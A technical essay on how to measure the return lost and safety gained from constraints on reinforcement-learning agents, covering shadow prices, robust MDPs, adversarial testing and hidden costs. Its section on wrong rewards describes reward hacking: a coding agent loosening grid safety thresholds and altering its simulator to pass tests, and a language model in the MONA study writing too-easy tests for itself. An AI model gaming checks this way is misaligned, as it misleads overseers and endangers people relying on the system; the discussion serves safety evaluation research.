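Suppose the company replaces the ban on the bridge with a budget, so that the agent may take the bridge with a probability of at most *d*. The best nominal return is then

v(d) = 94 + 6d

The **shadow price** of a constraint is the rate at which the return rises as the designer loosens the constraint. Here it is 6, the slope of v(d). Raising the budget from 0 to 0.01 increases the nominal return by 0.06 but lowers the worst-case return by 2.6.

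Shadow prices also come out of a second calculation, the dual of the constrained problem. Instead of forbidding harm above the budget, the designer charges the agent a fine of μ for each unit of harm and refunds the fine on the first *d* units:

L(π, μ) = R(π, P₀) − μ(C(π) − d)

The fine μ, which may not be negative, is called a **Lagrange multiplier**. Let g(μ) be the highest value of L over the baseline class. Policies within the budget never pay a net fine, so g(μ) is at least v(d) for every μ. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds:

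minimize g(μ) over μ ≥ 0

For the delivery agent, C is the probability of taking the bridge, and

g(μ) = μd + max(100 − μ, 94)

When the fine μ is below 6, the agent's best route is the bridge, and raising the fine lowers the bound. Above 6, its best route is the main road, and raising the fine increases the bound whenever *d* is positive. The bound is lowest at μ = 6, where it equals 94 + 6*d*, the best return within the budget. The lowest bound also equals the best return within the budget in constrained Markov decision processes with known transitions, because those problems are linear programs. The multiplier that gives the lowest bound is then the slope of the trade-off curve.

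The weight λ in Xu and Mannor's method provides the same information. Dividing their weighted sum by λ gives R(π, P₀) + ((1 − λ)/λ) W(π), so (1 − λ)/λ is the nominal return that the planner will give up for one more point of worst-case return. This ratio is 6/260, or about 0.023, at the weight where the agent switches routes.

Bertsimas and Sim derived a shadow price for their budget Γ, the number of uncertain quantities that may take their worst values together. Their Theorem 4 states that, if the problem has unique primal and dual solutions, the derivative of the best value with respect to Γ is

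−z* × q*

Here z* is the best value of the threshold in the protection term, and q* is the value of one more unit of capacity. A small increase in Γ uses up capacity at the rate z*, and each unit used up costs q*. Suppose the planner can divide the goods in a load, z* is 5 kg, and a kilogram of capacity is worth $2. Raising Γ by 0.1 then uses up 0.5 kg of capacity and costs $1.

A shadow price describes small changes in a constraint, so it can be a poor guide to the return lost to the whole constraint. Suppose the delivery agent could also use a tunnel that returns 97 and causes an expected harm of 0.2, compared with 1 for the bridge and 0 for the main road. As the harm budget rises from 0 to 0.2, the agent moves from the main road to the tunnel and gains 15 points per unit of budget. From 0.2 to 1, it moves from the tunnel to the bridge and gains only 3.75 points per unit. The nominal price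 of a zero budget is still 6 (15 × 0.2 + 3.75 × 0.8), whereas multiplying the first slope by the whole range would give 15.

### Check the slopes of a published frontier

Slopes also help check researchers' claims about a trade-off curve. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, plan how to station 20 groups of aircraft, munitions and other military assets across eight bases. A setting ε controls how hostile the planning scenarios are. To measure the trade-off, the researchers compare the assets' worst-case readiness in 50 separate hostile scenarios with the loss in average strategic value of the chosen bases.

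| Setting ε | Worst-case readiness | Loss of strategic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2612 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2596 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2708 | 2.06% |
| 0.8 | 0.3088 | 10.72% |

Norris and colleagues write that the middle setting of 0.4 "captures most of the robustness gain" at a return cost of 2.1%. However, the gain at 0.4 is 0.0096, which is only 20% of the full gain of 0.0476 (0.3088 − 0.2612). The return cost at 0.4 is 19% of the full return cost.

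Readiness rises by 0.47 per unit of lost value up to the middle setting and by 0.44 after it, so the curve is nearly straight, although they also describe it as having strongly diminishing returns. The difference between the two rates is too small to mean much in an average over five random seeds. In a later sweep with ten seeds, the middle setting gave their robust optimizer only 8% of its full gain in the Pacific and 3% in Europe.

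Part of the confusion may come from reading the setting as an amount of protection. Changing it from 0 to 0.2 has almost no effect, because the ranking of the bases stays nearly the same. Plotting protection directly against cost avoids this problem.

### Multipliers in training are unreliable prices

For a learned agent nobody knows the curve v(d), so many algorithms adjust the multiplier during training. After each batch of episodes they set

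μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − d))

where η is a small step size. The fine rises when measured harm exceeds the budget and falls when harm is below it. This can make the agent's behaviour swing back and forth. A delivery agent that responds perfectly to the fine always takes the bridge when μ is just below 6 and never takes it when μ is just above 6. The algorithm keeps crossing that point, and the agent alternates between exceeding the budget and leaving it unused. A single reading of μ from such a run is a poor estimate of the slope.

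*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) found that fluctuations in the multiplier kept agents from consistently staying within their budgets. Its benchmark has six tasks in the video game Doom, in which agents learn from screen images. In one task, the agent earns reward for descending into a cave and incurs a cost for damage from falls. The table compares an unconstrained agent with two agents that had the same budget, one using the simple update above and the other using a controller that reacts more smoothly.

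| Agent in the cave task, easiest level | Return | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 243 | 476 |
| Simple multiplier update | 147 | 45 |
| Smoother controller | 232 | 44 |

An evaluator would estimate that the budget reduces return by 96 points using the simple update, but by only 12 using the smoother controller, although the two agents caused almost the same harm. At least 84 of the 96 points are therefore due to training shortfall.

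Tomilin and colleagues also retrained the agent with the simple update under a higher and a lower budget in each task. Harm rose and fell with the budget, and stricter budgets gave lower returns, but in some tasks the change in return was out of proportion to the change in budget. Some of this disproportion may be real, since the true curve of best achievable return against budget can bend. But its slope never rises as the budget grows, because an agent can always randomize between two policies. If the measured slope rises by more than random error can explain, at least one of the runs fell short of the best return possible under its budget.

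A fixed penalty avoids the fluctuations, but training can still miss the best policy for that penalty. Tomilin and colleagues tried four penalties per unit of harm, but the rewards they published for this test appear to contain an error. They list 610 for the smallest penalty, 0.1, although an agent that reaches the bottom of the cave earns about 243. They seem to have added back all of the harm when training had subtracted only a tenth of it. Removing the excess gives 242, and the same correction reduces the 442 listed for a penalty of 0.5 to 242.

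The next table shows this correction applied to a task in which the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. The last column gives every agent's score with a penalty of 1.

| Penalty used in training | Corrected return | Harm | Return minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 45.5 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The agent trained with a penalty of 1 should have the highest score in the last column, but the agent trained with 0.5 beats it by about 10 points, so it is at least that far short of the best policy for its own objective. The slope of the curve between the two agents is about 1.6 points of return per unit of harm. If both agents had the best policies for their objectives, the slope would have to lie between the two penalties, 0.5 and 1. Scoring every agent under every penalty requires no extra training and can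 reveal a shortfall that would not be obvious from a plot of the curve.

### Test a prohibition by removing it

A prohibition such as an action mask has no budget that the designer can loosen slightly. Rewriting it as a budget of zero does not produce a usable multiplier either. With d = 0, the bound g(μ) for the delivery agent is 94 for every μ of 6 or more, so all those multipliers solve the dual problem. The update used in training also fails to produce a usable one. Harm cannot fall below zero, so the update can never lower μ, and the final value depends on how many violations the agent committed while learning.

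Evaluators should instead remove the prohibition, find the best policy again and subtract the old return from the new one. With learned agents, training may fall short of the best policy, so each removal test needs the same precautions against this as any other comparison.

The strict version of the Doom benchmark shows how large those shortfalls can be. Any violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty, such as the agent losing all its collected weapons. Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that agents can always avoid harm, but in five of the six, the agent with a multiplier learned to do almost nothing. It earned 0.01 in a task about carrying weapons to a delivery zone. An agent trained without any cost signal earned 14.0 there and overloaded itself only about once in 14 episodes, because it had learned to leave heavy weapons alone. Most of the difference between the two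 returns is probably training shortfall, since a nearly harmless policy earned 14.

The cave task was the exception. The agent with a multiplier earned 194 under the strict rule and 147 under the ordinary budget. Its strict policy caused little enough damage to meet the ordinary budget too, so the agent trained with that budget earned at least 47 points less than the budget allowed.

### The prices of several constraints do not add up

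Suppose the delivery company has two rules, one against the bridge and one against the main road.

| Rules in force | Best permitted route | Nominal price |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bridge | 0 |
| No bridge | Main road | 6 |
| No main road | Bridge | 0 |
| Both | Ring road | 20 |

Alone, the ban on the main road doesn't reduce the agent's return, and the other rule reduces it by 6. Together they reduce it by 20, because the agent then needs the main road as a substitute for the bridge.

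Removal tests give yet another total. When both bans are in force, lifting only the ban on the bridge gains 20 points, and lifting only the ban on the main road gains 14. These gains add up to 34 points, more than the company could gain by lifting both bans.

Two overlapping rules cause the opposite error. If the company bans the bridge and also sets a weight limit that keeps the van off it, removing either rule alone changes nothing. An evaluator who tests the rules one at a time will report that neither lowers the return. If a manager then removes both because of that report, the van will use the bridge again, which raises the nominal return by 6 points and lowers the worst-case return by 260.

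Shadow prices do add up for small changes. Suppose the agent may take the bridge with a probability of at most d₁ and the main road with a probability of at most d₂. As long as the two budgets total no more than 1, the best nominal return is

80 + 20d₁ + 14d₂

Raising both budgets from 0 to 0.01 gains 0.34 points, the sum of the gains from raising each one alone. The same formula gives a gain of 34 points for raising both to 1, but the actual gain is 20 because the agent makes a single trip and can take only one route.

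Some reports need to divide the combined loss from several rules among them. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages the loss each rule adds over every order in which the company could adopt the rules. The ban on the bridge adds 6 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 13. The ban on the main road adds 0 if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its share is 7. The shares add up to the total of 20, but neither share equals what the company would gain by lifting that rule alone.

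Combining several harms into one cost hides the interaction altogether. In another Doom task, the cost is the number of bystanders the agent kills plus 0.04 times the health it loses. A single multiplier then applies to the sum, so it doesn't show how much return the agent gives up to protect the bystanders. Tomilin and colleagues suggest splitting this cost into two constraints.

Ten rules have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing a learned agent may require new training runs for each combination. A practical alternative is to test the full set, the set without each individual rule, and the set without each group of overlapping rules.

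## Measure the benefit under adverse conditions

The usual measure of off-nominal benefit is the restricted agent's worst-case return minus the baseline agent's. With four routes and two conditions, a designer can read both worst-case returns from a table. For a longer task with a small, known model, the designer can calculate them. For a neural network that controls a robot, evaluators have to search for bad conditions, and any they miss make the agent look safer than it is.

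### Calculate the worst case one step at a time

A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set where an ordinary one has a single table of transition probabilities. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui introduced the standard version in 2005. Let U(s, a) be the set of possible next-state probabilities after action *a* in state *s*. If a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, its worst-case return from there is

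W(s) = r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)W(s′)

This is the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy. The evaluator solves it by repetition:

1. Guess a value W(s) for every state, such as zero.
2. For each state, find the probabilities in U(s, a) that give the lowest average of the guessed values of the next states.
3. Put that average into the equation to get a new guess for the state, and repeat until the guesses stop changing.

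Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove 99% of it.

Suppose the nominal model says a van reaches a clear road worth 80 with probability 0.9 and a jam worth 30 with probability 0.1, for an average of 75. If the uncertainty set allows ten percentage points of probability to shift, the worst case moves them from the clear road to the jam, and the average falls to 70. With a fuel cost of 2 and γ = 0.9, the van's current position is then worth 61 instead of 65.5.

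The designer can find the best worst-case return that any policy can achieve by maximizing the right-hand side over all actions in each state. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) uses this version. The result is also an upper limit on the worst-case return of any constrained agent.

### Independent worst cases can overstate the danger

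This calculation works only for rectangular uncertainty sets, which treat the conditions in each state as independent. Real hazards often link the conditions in different states. Suppose a van drives out along an exposed road and back, and each leg returns 50 in calm weather. A west wind lowers the return by 10 on the way out and raises it by 10 on the way back, and an east wind does the reverse. The round trip returns 100 in any wind, but the rectangular calculation gives 80 because the two legs are different states and it assumes a headwind on both.

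The rectangular set contains all the real conditions plus some impossible ones, so it can understate a single policy's worst-case return but never overstate it. The benefit is the difference between two such returns, so it can be wrong in either direction. For example, a safety rule might send the van along a sheltered road that returns 90 in all weather. Without the rule, the van's true worst-case return is 100, but the rectangular calculation gives 80. The rule's benefit then appears to be 90 − 80 = 10 when it is actually 90 − 100 = −10, so a harmful rule looks useful.

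*Robust Markov Decision Process* describes a less pessimistic kind of set. The transition probabilities in every state are fixed mixtures of a few shared factors, as when a patient's genes affect the course of a disease at every stage. Each factor can take its worst value separately, but a change in one factor affects every state that depends on it. The policy that does best in the worst case is still quick to compute.

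The paper compares the two kinds of set on two small problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out. In the other, a doctor chooses between low, medium and high doses for a patient whose health can change at every step. The table shows the results when each probability, or each entry of a factor, may be wrong by up to 0.09. The nominal policy is the one with the highest nominal return, scaled to 100, and the robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case return.

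| Problem and uncertainty set | Nominal return the robust policy gives up | Worst case, nominal policy | Worst case, robust policy | Worst-case benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, independent states | 2.19 | 85.46 | 86.62 | 1.16 |
| Machine, shared factors | 0 | 90.04 | 90.04 | 0 |
| Patient, independent states | 10.44 | 31.51 | 38.69 | 7.18 |
| Patient, shared factors | 7.08 | 35.63 | 36.56 | 0.93 |

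With independent states, the machine's nominal policy loses 14.54 points in the worst case. The best possible protection recovers only 1.16 of those points, so no constraint could add more than that to the policy's worst case for this machine and uncertainty set. Most of the loss comes from conditions that hurt every policy. A large drop under adverse conditions is therefore weak evidence that a constraint would help.

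With shared factors, the nominal policy is already the best protected policy for the machine, so the benefit disappears. Linking the states may not explain the whole change, because the two sets also differ in size. For the action that the nominal policy takes in a given state, the independent set allows the probabilities to change by a total of about 0.40, because the worst case can use the allowance for both actions on that one. The shared-factor set allows only about 0.28. The larger allowance is 41% greater, and the nominal policy's loss is 46% greater under it, so size alone may explain most of the difference.

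A policy that guards against an overstated danger can also lower the return under ordinary bad luck. The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of transition probabilities, each within 0.09 of its nominal value. For the machine, the nominal policy averaged 97.55 and the policy designed for independent states averaged 95.79. For the patient, the policy designed for independent states averaged 64.9 and the one designed for shared factors averaged 73.8.

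### How bad the nominally best policy can be

The machine's robust policy gains very little, but Panaganti and Kalathil prove that the gain can be enormous in other problems. Their theorem needs an uncertainty set with only two models, the nominal one and one alternative. It states that for some such problem, and every discount factor above a certain value,

worst-case return of the nominally best policy ≤ best worst-case return − c/(1 − γ)

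where *c* is a positive constant. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no two policies can differ by more than 1/(1 − γ). The nominally best policy can therefore fall short by a fixed share of the largest possible difference. In order of magnitude, it is as bad in the worst case as a policy chosen arbitrarily.

The example of a van that must choose a permanent depot shows that two models are enough. In the nominal model, the city depot earns 1 per step from the next step onwards. In the alternative model, it earns nothing because of a new traffic ban. A suburban depot earns 0.9 per step in both models.

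| Depot, with γ = 0.99 | Return in the nominal model | Return in the alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| City | 99 | 0 |
| Suburb | 89.1 | 89.1 |

The policy with the highest nominal return chooses the city depot, and its worst-case return is 0, the lowest possible. A rule against the city depot reduces the nominal return by 9.9 and raises the worst-case return by 89.1. Both differences grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, they are 99.9 and 899.1.

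The van can't correct its choice, and it has a good alternative that the traffic ban doesn't affect. The machine's operator can repair the machine later, and the faster wear affects every available policy. Designers can tell which case is closer to their own by checking whether early decisions are hard to reverse and what else the agent could have done. The theorem shows only that such problems exist, not how common they are.

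### Robust agents in altered simulations

Most learned controllers have too many states to solve the robust Bellman equation, so researchers alter the simulator and measure how well the agents perform. In *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues compared 20 learning algorithms, 14 designed for robustness and six standard. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. The main comparison covers 220 altered conditions across walking, driving, navigation and object-handling tasks. Each condition makes one change, such as weakening the motors or setting gravity to between 60% and 140% of normal.

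Chen and colleagues sorted the conditions into four levels of severity and put all the tasks on a common scale, with fixed reference returns at 0 and 100. On average, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the most severe level. Both groups scored lower as severity increased.

Some of this advantage comes from the algorithms that the robust methods extend. For example, three methods that learn from futures simulated by a generative model scored 9.8 points above the average of the six standard algorithms, but only 2.5 points above the standard algorithm that all three extend, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9. Two groups of methods that learn by interacting with a simulator gained more, scoring 5.5 and 6.6 points above their own base algorithms. But two of those methods trained for about 5 million steps, compared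 with 2 million for their base algorithm, so extra training may account for part of the gain.

DR-SAC was also trained on some of the test conditions. It randomizes physical properties during training, and on the running and hopping tasks it varied them by up to 10% in either direction, which includes the mildest test conditions on those tasks, changes of exactly 10%. A robust method's lead should shrink once the tests go beyond the range it was trained on.

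The kind of change a method was designed for only partly predicted where it would do well. In a separate test on a hopping robot, DR-SAC led its group under altered physics, as intended, but also under delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against falsified observations, led when observations were falsified and also when the robot's actions were distorted. Among algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset, the leader varied with the kind of disturbance.

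The robust algorithms' leads of 10.3 and 5.1 points were measured only under altered conditions, so they don't show how much return is lost under nominal conditions. Measuring that loss requires the same comparison in the unaltered simulator. If the robust algorithms led there too, it would suggest that the standard agents had not been trained well enough, not that robustness involves no loss of return. The share of its unaltered score that an agent keeps under altered conditions can't replace this comparison, because an agent that performs poorly everywhere can keep 100%.

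All these scores are averages over a list of conditions that is the same for every agent. They show how an agent copes with a range of changes, but measuring its worst-case return requires searching for the conditions that lower its return most.

### Why a search makes agents look safer

A search tests only part of the uncertainty set, and the lowest return in a part can't be below the lowest return in the whole. The estimated worst-case return is therefore too high, or at best correct. Call the excess the search error. Then

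measured benefit = true benefit + search error of the restricted agent − search error of the baseline agent

The measured benefit is too high if the search for adverse conditions is weaker against the restricted agent, and too low if it is weaker against the baseline agent. Suppose a landslide could also hit the main road and reduce the return there to −50. An evaluator who tests only bridge closures, because the ban concerns the bridge, reports a benefit of 60 − (−200) = 260, but the true benefit is −50 − (−200) = 150.

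Random testing can miss the worst conditions by a wide margin. If 1% of the conditions in the set are dangerous, 220 random tests miss them all 11% of the time. If 0.1% are dangerous, the tests miss them all 80% of the time. The worst conditions are even harder to find in the machine problem, where the nominal policy averaged 97.55 over 10,000 random draws with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The worst case of 85.46 is about 11 standard deviations below that average, so even many more draws would be very unlikely to come near it.

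Testing one factor at a time has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues took their strongest algorithm of each type and combined several disturbances, such as lower friction, pushes and delayed commands. The combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance did, and both algorithms scored less than half of what they had without disturbances.

Random error can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If 100 conditions all have a true return of 60 and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the lowest measurement will be about 47 on average. Rerunning the apparent worst condition with fresh episodes removes this bias, but it can't reveal a worse condition that the search missed.

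For a small problem, the evaluator can use the two kinds of estimate together. A rectangular set that contains all the real conditions gives a lower limit on worst-case return, and a search through real conditions gives an upper limit. If the limits are 55 and 62 for the restricted agent and −210 and −200 for the baseline agent, the benefit is between 255 and 272.

### What 2,328 attackers per agent reveal

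Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots whose observations a learned attacker can slightly falsify. They tested 24 agents, one for each combination of eight training methods and three robots, and trained 2,328 attackers with different settings against each agent. Earlier studies used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216. The attacks took about 1,382 processor-hours per agent, or 33,168 in total.

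None of the three families of attackers found the lowest return for every agent. RS found it for 13 of the 24 agents with only 432 attackers, SA-RL for eight with 600, and PA-AD for three with 1,296. One running robot earned 4,681 under the strongest RS attack but only 3,728 under SA-RL. Giving each agent the same number of attackers therefore doesn't make the search equally strong, because a family may work well against one agent and badly against another.

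Andam and colleagues also publish each agent's return without an attack, so readers can compare cost and benefit directly. In the first three rows of the table, the change is an added penalty for letting small errors in the observations alter the agent's actions. In the last row, the agent already has this penalty, and the change is to adjust the penalty's weight automatically during training.

| Robot and original method | Return lost without an attack | Gain in lowest return found |
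|---|---|---|
| Running robot, WocaR-RL | 880 | 4,486 |
| Walking robot, WocaR-RL | 1,603 | 4,259 |
| Running robot, Radial | −1,218 | 586 |
| Hopping robot, fixed penalty | 1,280 | −55 |

The penalty greatly improved both WocaR-RL agents' return under attack and reduced their ordinary return by much less. The Radial agent improved on both measures, which suggests that its original version had a large training shortfall. The hopping robot lost over a third of its ordinary return and did no better under attack.

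A stricter setting did not always bring more protection. In another of the methods, the designer sets a target for the largest loss of return to tolerate under attack. The running robot earned 4,680 under the RS attacks when this target was 20% of its ordinary return, but only 888 when it was 10%. Evaluators therefore have to measure an agent's protection rather than infer it from the setting.

Even with this large search, the agents probably look somewhat safer than they are. Andam and colleagues tested several trained versions of each method and reported the one that did best under attack, so the reported result may be partly luck. They also summarized the returns by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. An agent that fell over in one episode in five could therefore show no loss, although the ordinary average would include those falls.

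### Set the terms of the test in advance

Evaluators should write down the uncertainty set before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep changing it until the constraint looks worthwhile. Panaganti and Kalathil, for example, used test results to choose the size of theirs. On a game about crossing a frozen lake, they trained policies for 16 sizes and picked the size that gave the highest win rate under the test conditions, 1.2. That is a reasonable way to tune a policy, but measuring the policy's benefit would then require new conditions. The choice of 1.2 is also odd, because the distance they define can't exceed 1, so all sizes from 1 upwards describe the same set.

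Measurements from real use can help set the range of test conditions. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. They used logs from the real robot to place its usual delay, 83 milliseconds, at the second of four severity levels, so the test included conditions both milder and harsher than normal operation.

The test conditions should include hazards that the constraint does not target. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers often design robust policies for one type of uncertainty and test them in one-off environments. Testing only the targeted hazard measures how well the constraint protects against it, but can't reveal a new weakness elsewhere, such as heavier dependence on the main road.

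The search for adverse conditions should start afresh against each agent, just as someone attacking a language-model agent would adapt the wording to the target. Both searches should use the same computing budget and the same families of attack. The evaluator should plot the lowest return found against the effort spent, because a curve that is still falling means the search stopped too early. The evaluator should also test both agents under every bad condition found for either one. This takes little computation and, apart from random error, can only lower the estimated worst cases. The final figures should come from fresh episodes.

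The results should cover every level of severity, starting at zero. The difference at zero is the measured gap, so one plot shows both the return lost to the constraint and its benefit as conditions worsen. Results at a single level can be misleading, as the shrinking lead of the robust algorithms shows. Weaker and stronger gravity should have separate curves, since an average of the two could hide a failure in one direction.

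Each kind of disturbance needs its own scale too. In the battery task, the strongest blur changed the camera images by only 13% but cut the policy's performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

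## Find the benefits that the return does not record

A constraint can be useful even when nothing unusual happens, if it prevents harm that the return leaves out. A rule that keeps a delivery van on the main road may reduce wear on an old bridge, but the company's reward includes only parcels, fuel and delay. Evaluators have to measure such benefits separately, and the harm is sometimes so rare that no ordinary test will reveal it.

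### Two robots that open the same drawer

Chen and colleagues tested several learning methods on a simulated robot arm that has to pull open a drawer. Two of them, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. Both vary friction, mass and delays during training so that the robot learns to cope with them. SPiDR-PPO also caps a cost for straining the joints against their limits, and it adds to that cost wherever its simulated versions of the physics predict different next states.

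The joint cost had a budget of 20 per episode. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO in none. The constraint would seem to make no difference to an evaluator who looked only at success rates, but an engineer who has to replace worn joints would prefer SPiDR-PPO.

The constraint could still lower the return even though the success rates are equal. Success meant opening the drawer by more than 30 centimetres, so a slow, clumsy pull counted as much as a quick one. Chen and colleagues also measured success under 14 altered conditions, all outside the range used in training, so the 99.6% is not a nominal return. The share of episodes within the budget doesn't show by how much DR-PPO exceeded it, because a joint cost of 21 and a joint cost of 2,000 each count as one failure.

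Choosing the agent with the best score can mean choosing a less robust one. In a humanoid walking task, the two highest-scoring policies kept the robot upright for a full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived late.

### Score agents on a function they never see

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, helped establish the practice of scoring agents on something hidden from them. It contains eight small tasks on a grid. Each has a reward function, which the agent receives during training, and a performance function, which only the evaluators see. In one task, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. The reward counts only steps and reaching the goal, while the performance function also deducts points for trapping the box.

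Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem if the reward function differs from the hidden function, and a robustness problem if the two are the same. The two standard algorithms they tested generally earned high rewards on the specification problems but did poorly on the hidden function. The tasks are meant to test general methods for avoiding such harm. The designers could have added the box to the reward, but patching the reward of one task would have taught them little about the next.

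The same approach works on larger tasks. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, agents received rewards and 40 demonstrations by people steering with a keyboard, but no information about the cost of violations. The table shows results for a task in which a small robot drives past hazards to a series of goals.

| Policy | Reward | Hidden cost |
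|---|---|---|
| SAC, trained on reward alone | 27.47 | 49.15 |
| PPO, trained on reward alone | 23.64 | 60.99 |
| ICRL, which infers constraints from the demonstrations | 23.21 | 62.60 |
| SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations | 7.17 | 44.80 |
| SafeQIL, the paper's own method | 5.27 | 34.22 |
| Human demonstrators | 11.39 | 0 |

SafeQIL earned 22 points less reward than SAC and reduced the hidden cost by 30%. The human drivers earned only 16 points less than SAC and incurred no cost. If the agents can observe as much as the drivers could, at least 6 points of SafeQIL's loss come from a shortfall in training, and SafeQIL has yet to achieve most of the possible safety benefit.

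The choice of baseline matters for hidden costs too. The paper finds that ICRL has a higher cost than SAC. But ICRL extends PPO, and PPO with the same settings had almost the same reward and cost, so the inferred constraints apparently had little effect on either.

### An average can hide harm

Even a recorded harm can escape notice if the evaluator reports only its average. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can collect one point or stop at every step, and should collect no more than one point in total. A budget on the expected total allows the agent to continue with a fixed probability at each step, which is about one half if there is almost no discounting. The agent then collects nothing in half of the episodes, one point in a quarter, and more than one in the remaining quarter. It still meets its budget because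 the average is one. Collecting one point and then stopping would give the same average without ever breaking the limit, but the agent would need to know how much it has already collected.

Their method, UCP, gives the agent this running total. It also replaces the limit on average cost, E[C] ≤ b, with a limit on the average excess:

E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0

Here C is the total cost of an episode and *b* is the budget. An episode below the budget can't compensate for one above it. The next table compares UCP with a version that limits the average, on a task in which a simulated car pushes a box to a goal. Both had a budget of 25.

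| Constraint | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average | 12.0 | 20.5 | 35% | 46.9 |
| Limit on the excess (UCP) | 11.3 | 9.4 | 13% | 35.9 |

More than a third of the episodes exceeded the budget, typically by a wide margin, even though the average cost of 20.5 looks safe. UCP lowered the return by 0.7 points, or about 6%, and reduced the excess, averaged over all episodes, from 7.6 to 1.4.

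UCP's own constraint permits no episodes over budget, so the best policy that really obeys it might earn less than 11.3.

UCP also caused less than half as much harm on average, so part of its advantage may come from greater caution in general rather than from its attention to bad episodes. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same average harm. Two agents come close to this on another task, in which a small robot drives to goals. Both earned 25.4, and their average harm was nearly the same, at 12.6 for the version that limits the average with a budget of 5 and 12.0 for UCP with a budget of 25. But Moghimi and Ávila Pires count the episodes over budget only for a budget of 25, so it is unclear whether UCP had fewer bad episodes in this comparison.

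The share of episodes over budget can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how far over budget they go. On a task in which a robot circles inside a boundary, two of their agents had almost the same return (43.1 and 43.0), the same share of episodes over budget (0.2%) and similar average costs (5.0 and 4.5). In the episodes that exceeded the budget of 25, the cost averaged 26 for UCP and 300 for the other agent, which was trained with a limit on the average cost. These two averages come from only about ten of each agent's 5,000 episodes, and all ten could be from a single training run.

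On a task with a four-legged robot and a speed limit, UCP exceeded the budget in 40% of episodes, slightly more often than the 37% for the agent with a limit on the average, but its excess averaged 2.6 instead of 5.6. UCP gains nothing by staying well below the budget, so it often ends up close to it. Evaluators should therefore report the average harm, the share of episodes over the limit and the size of the excess. Where a single very bad episode matters, they should also report the worst episodes individually.

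### When the reward is wrong

In the examples so far, the reward measured the task reasonably well but left out some harms. A reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and it can pass the tests by altering the simulator.

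A rule against editing the thresholds and the simulator would lower this agent's return. But the grid's owner would lose nothing, because the agent earned that extra return by avoiding outages that should have happened. When the reward is wrong, the drop in return can overstate the owner's loss from a constraint, and the benefit has to be measured by the owner's true reward.

*MONA*, a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports experiments of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, which can teach an agent to set up a trick several steps ahead. In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. It can therefore get more reward by writing tests that are too easy. The MONA method trains the agent on each step's immediate reward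 plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future, so later rewards don't reinforce earlier steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tracked both the observed reward, which the agent trains on, and the true reward, which reflects what the designers wanted. With ordinary training, the observed reward rose while the true reward got worse. MONA produced a lower observed reward and a higher true reward than ordinary training did. An evaluator who saw only the observed reward would record a loss and miss the benefit.

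MONA changes the objective used to select a policy rather than forbidding any policies, so the gap in observed reward is not strictly the return lost to a constraint. An agent trained with MONA can still learn a one-step trick, and it may fail to learn a good long-term plan if the overseer can't see why the early steps are useful.

A smaller policy class can sometimes make a wrong reward safe to optimize. Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem about finite sets of policies that do not all visit the same states and actions equally often. For any true reward, there is a different proxy reward that is not constant and never reverses the order of two policies in the set. An agent that stays within the set and improves its return under that proxy never lowers its true return.

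However, the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer has. To use the result, the designer must compare how the proxy and the true reward rank the permitted policies, which requires at least some knowledge of the true reward. A constraint designed without that knowledge may remove harmless policies and leave the dangerous one in place.

### Sample from what people already do

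In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a restriction that limits harm even if nobody knows what the harm is. Her **quantilizer** starts from a trusted distribution T, such as the routes that experienced drivers choose. It ranks the options by return, keeps the top options that together hold a fraction *q* of T's probability, and picks one of them at random, with probabilities proportional to T. With *q* = 1 it chooses routes as the drivers do, and as *q* shrinks it comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest return.

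Let c(a) be the hidden cost of option *a*, which must not be negative. The bound follows in three steps:

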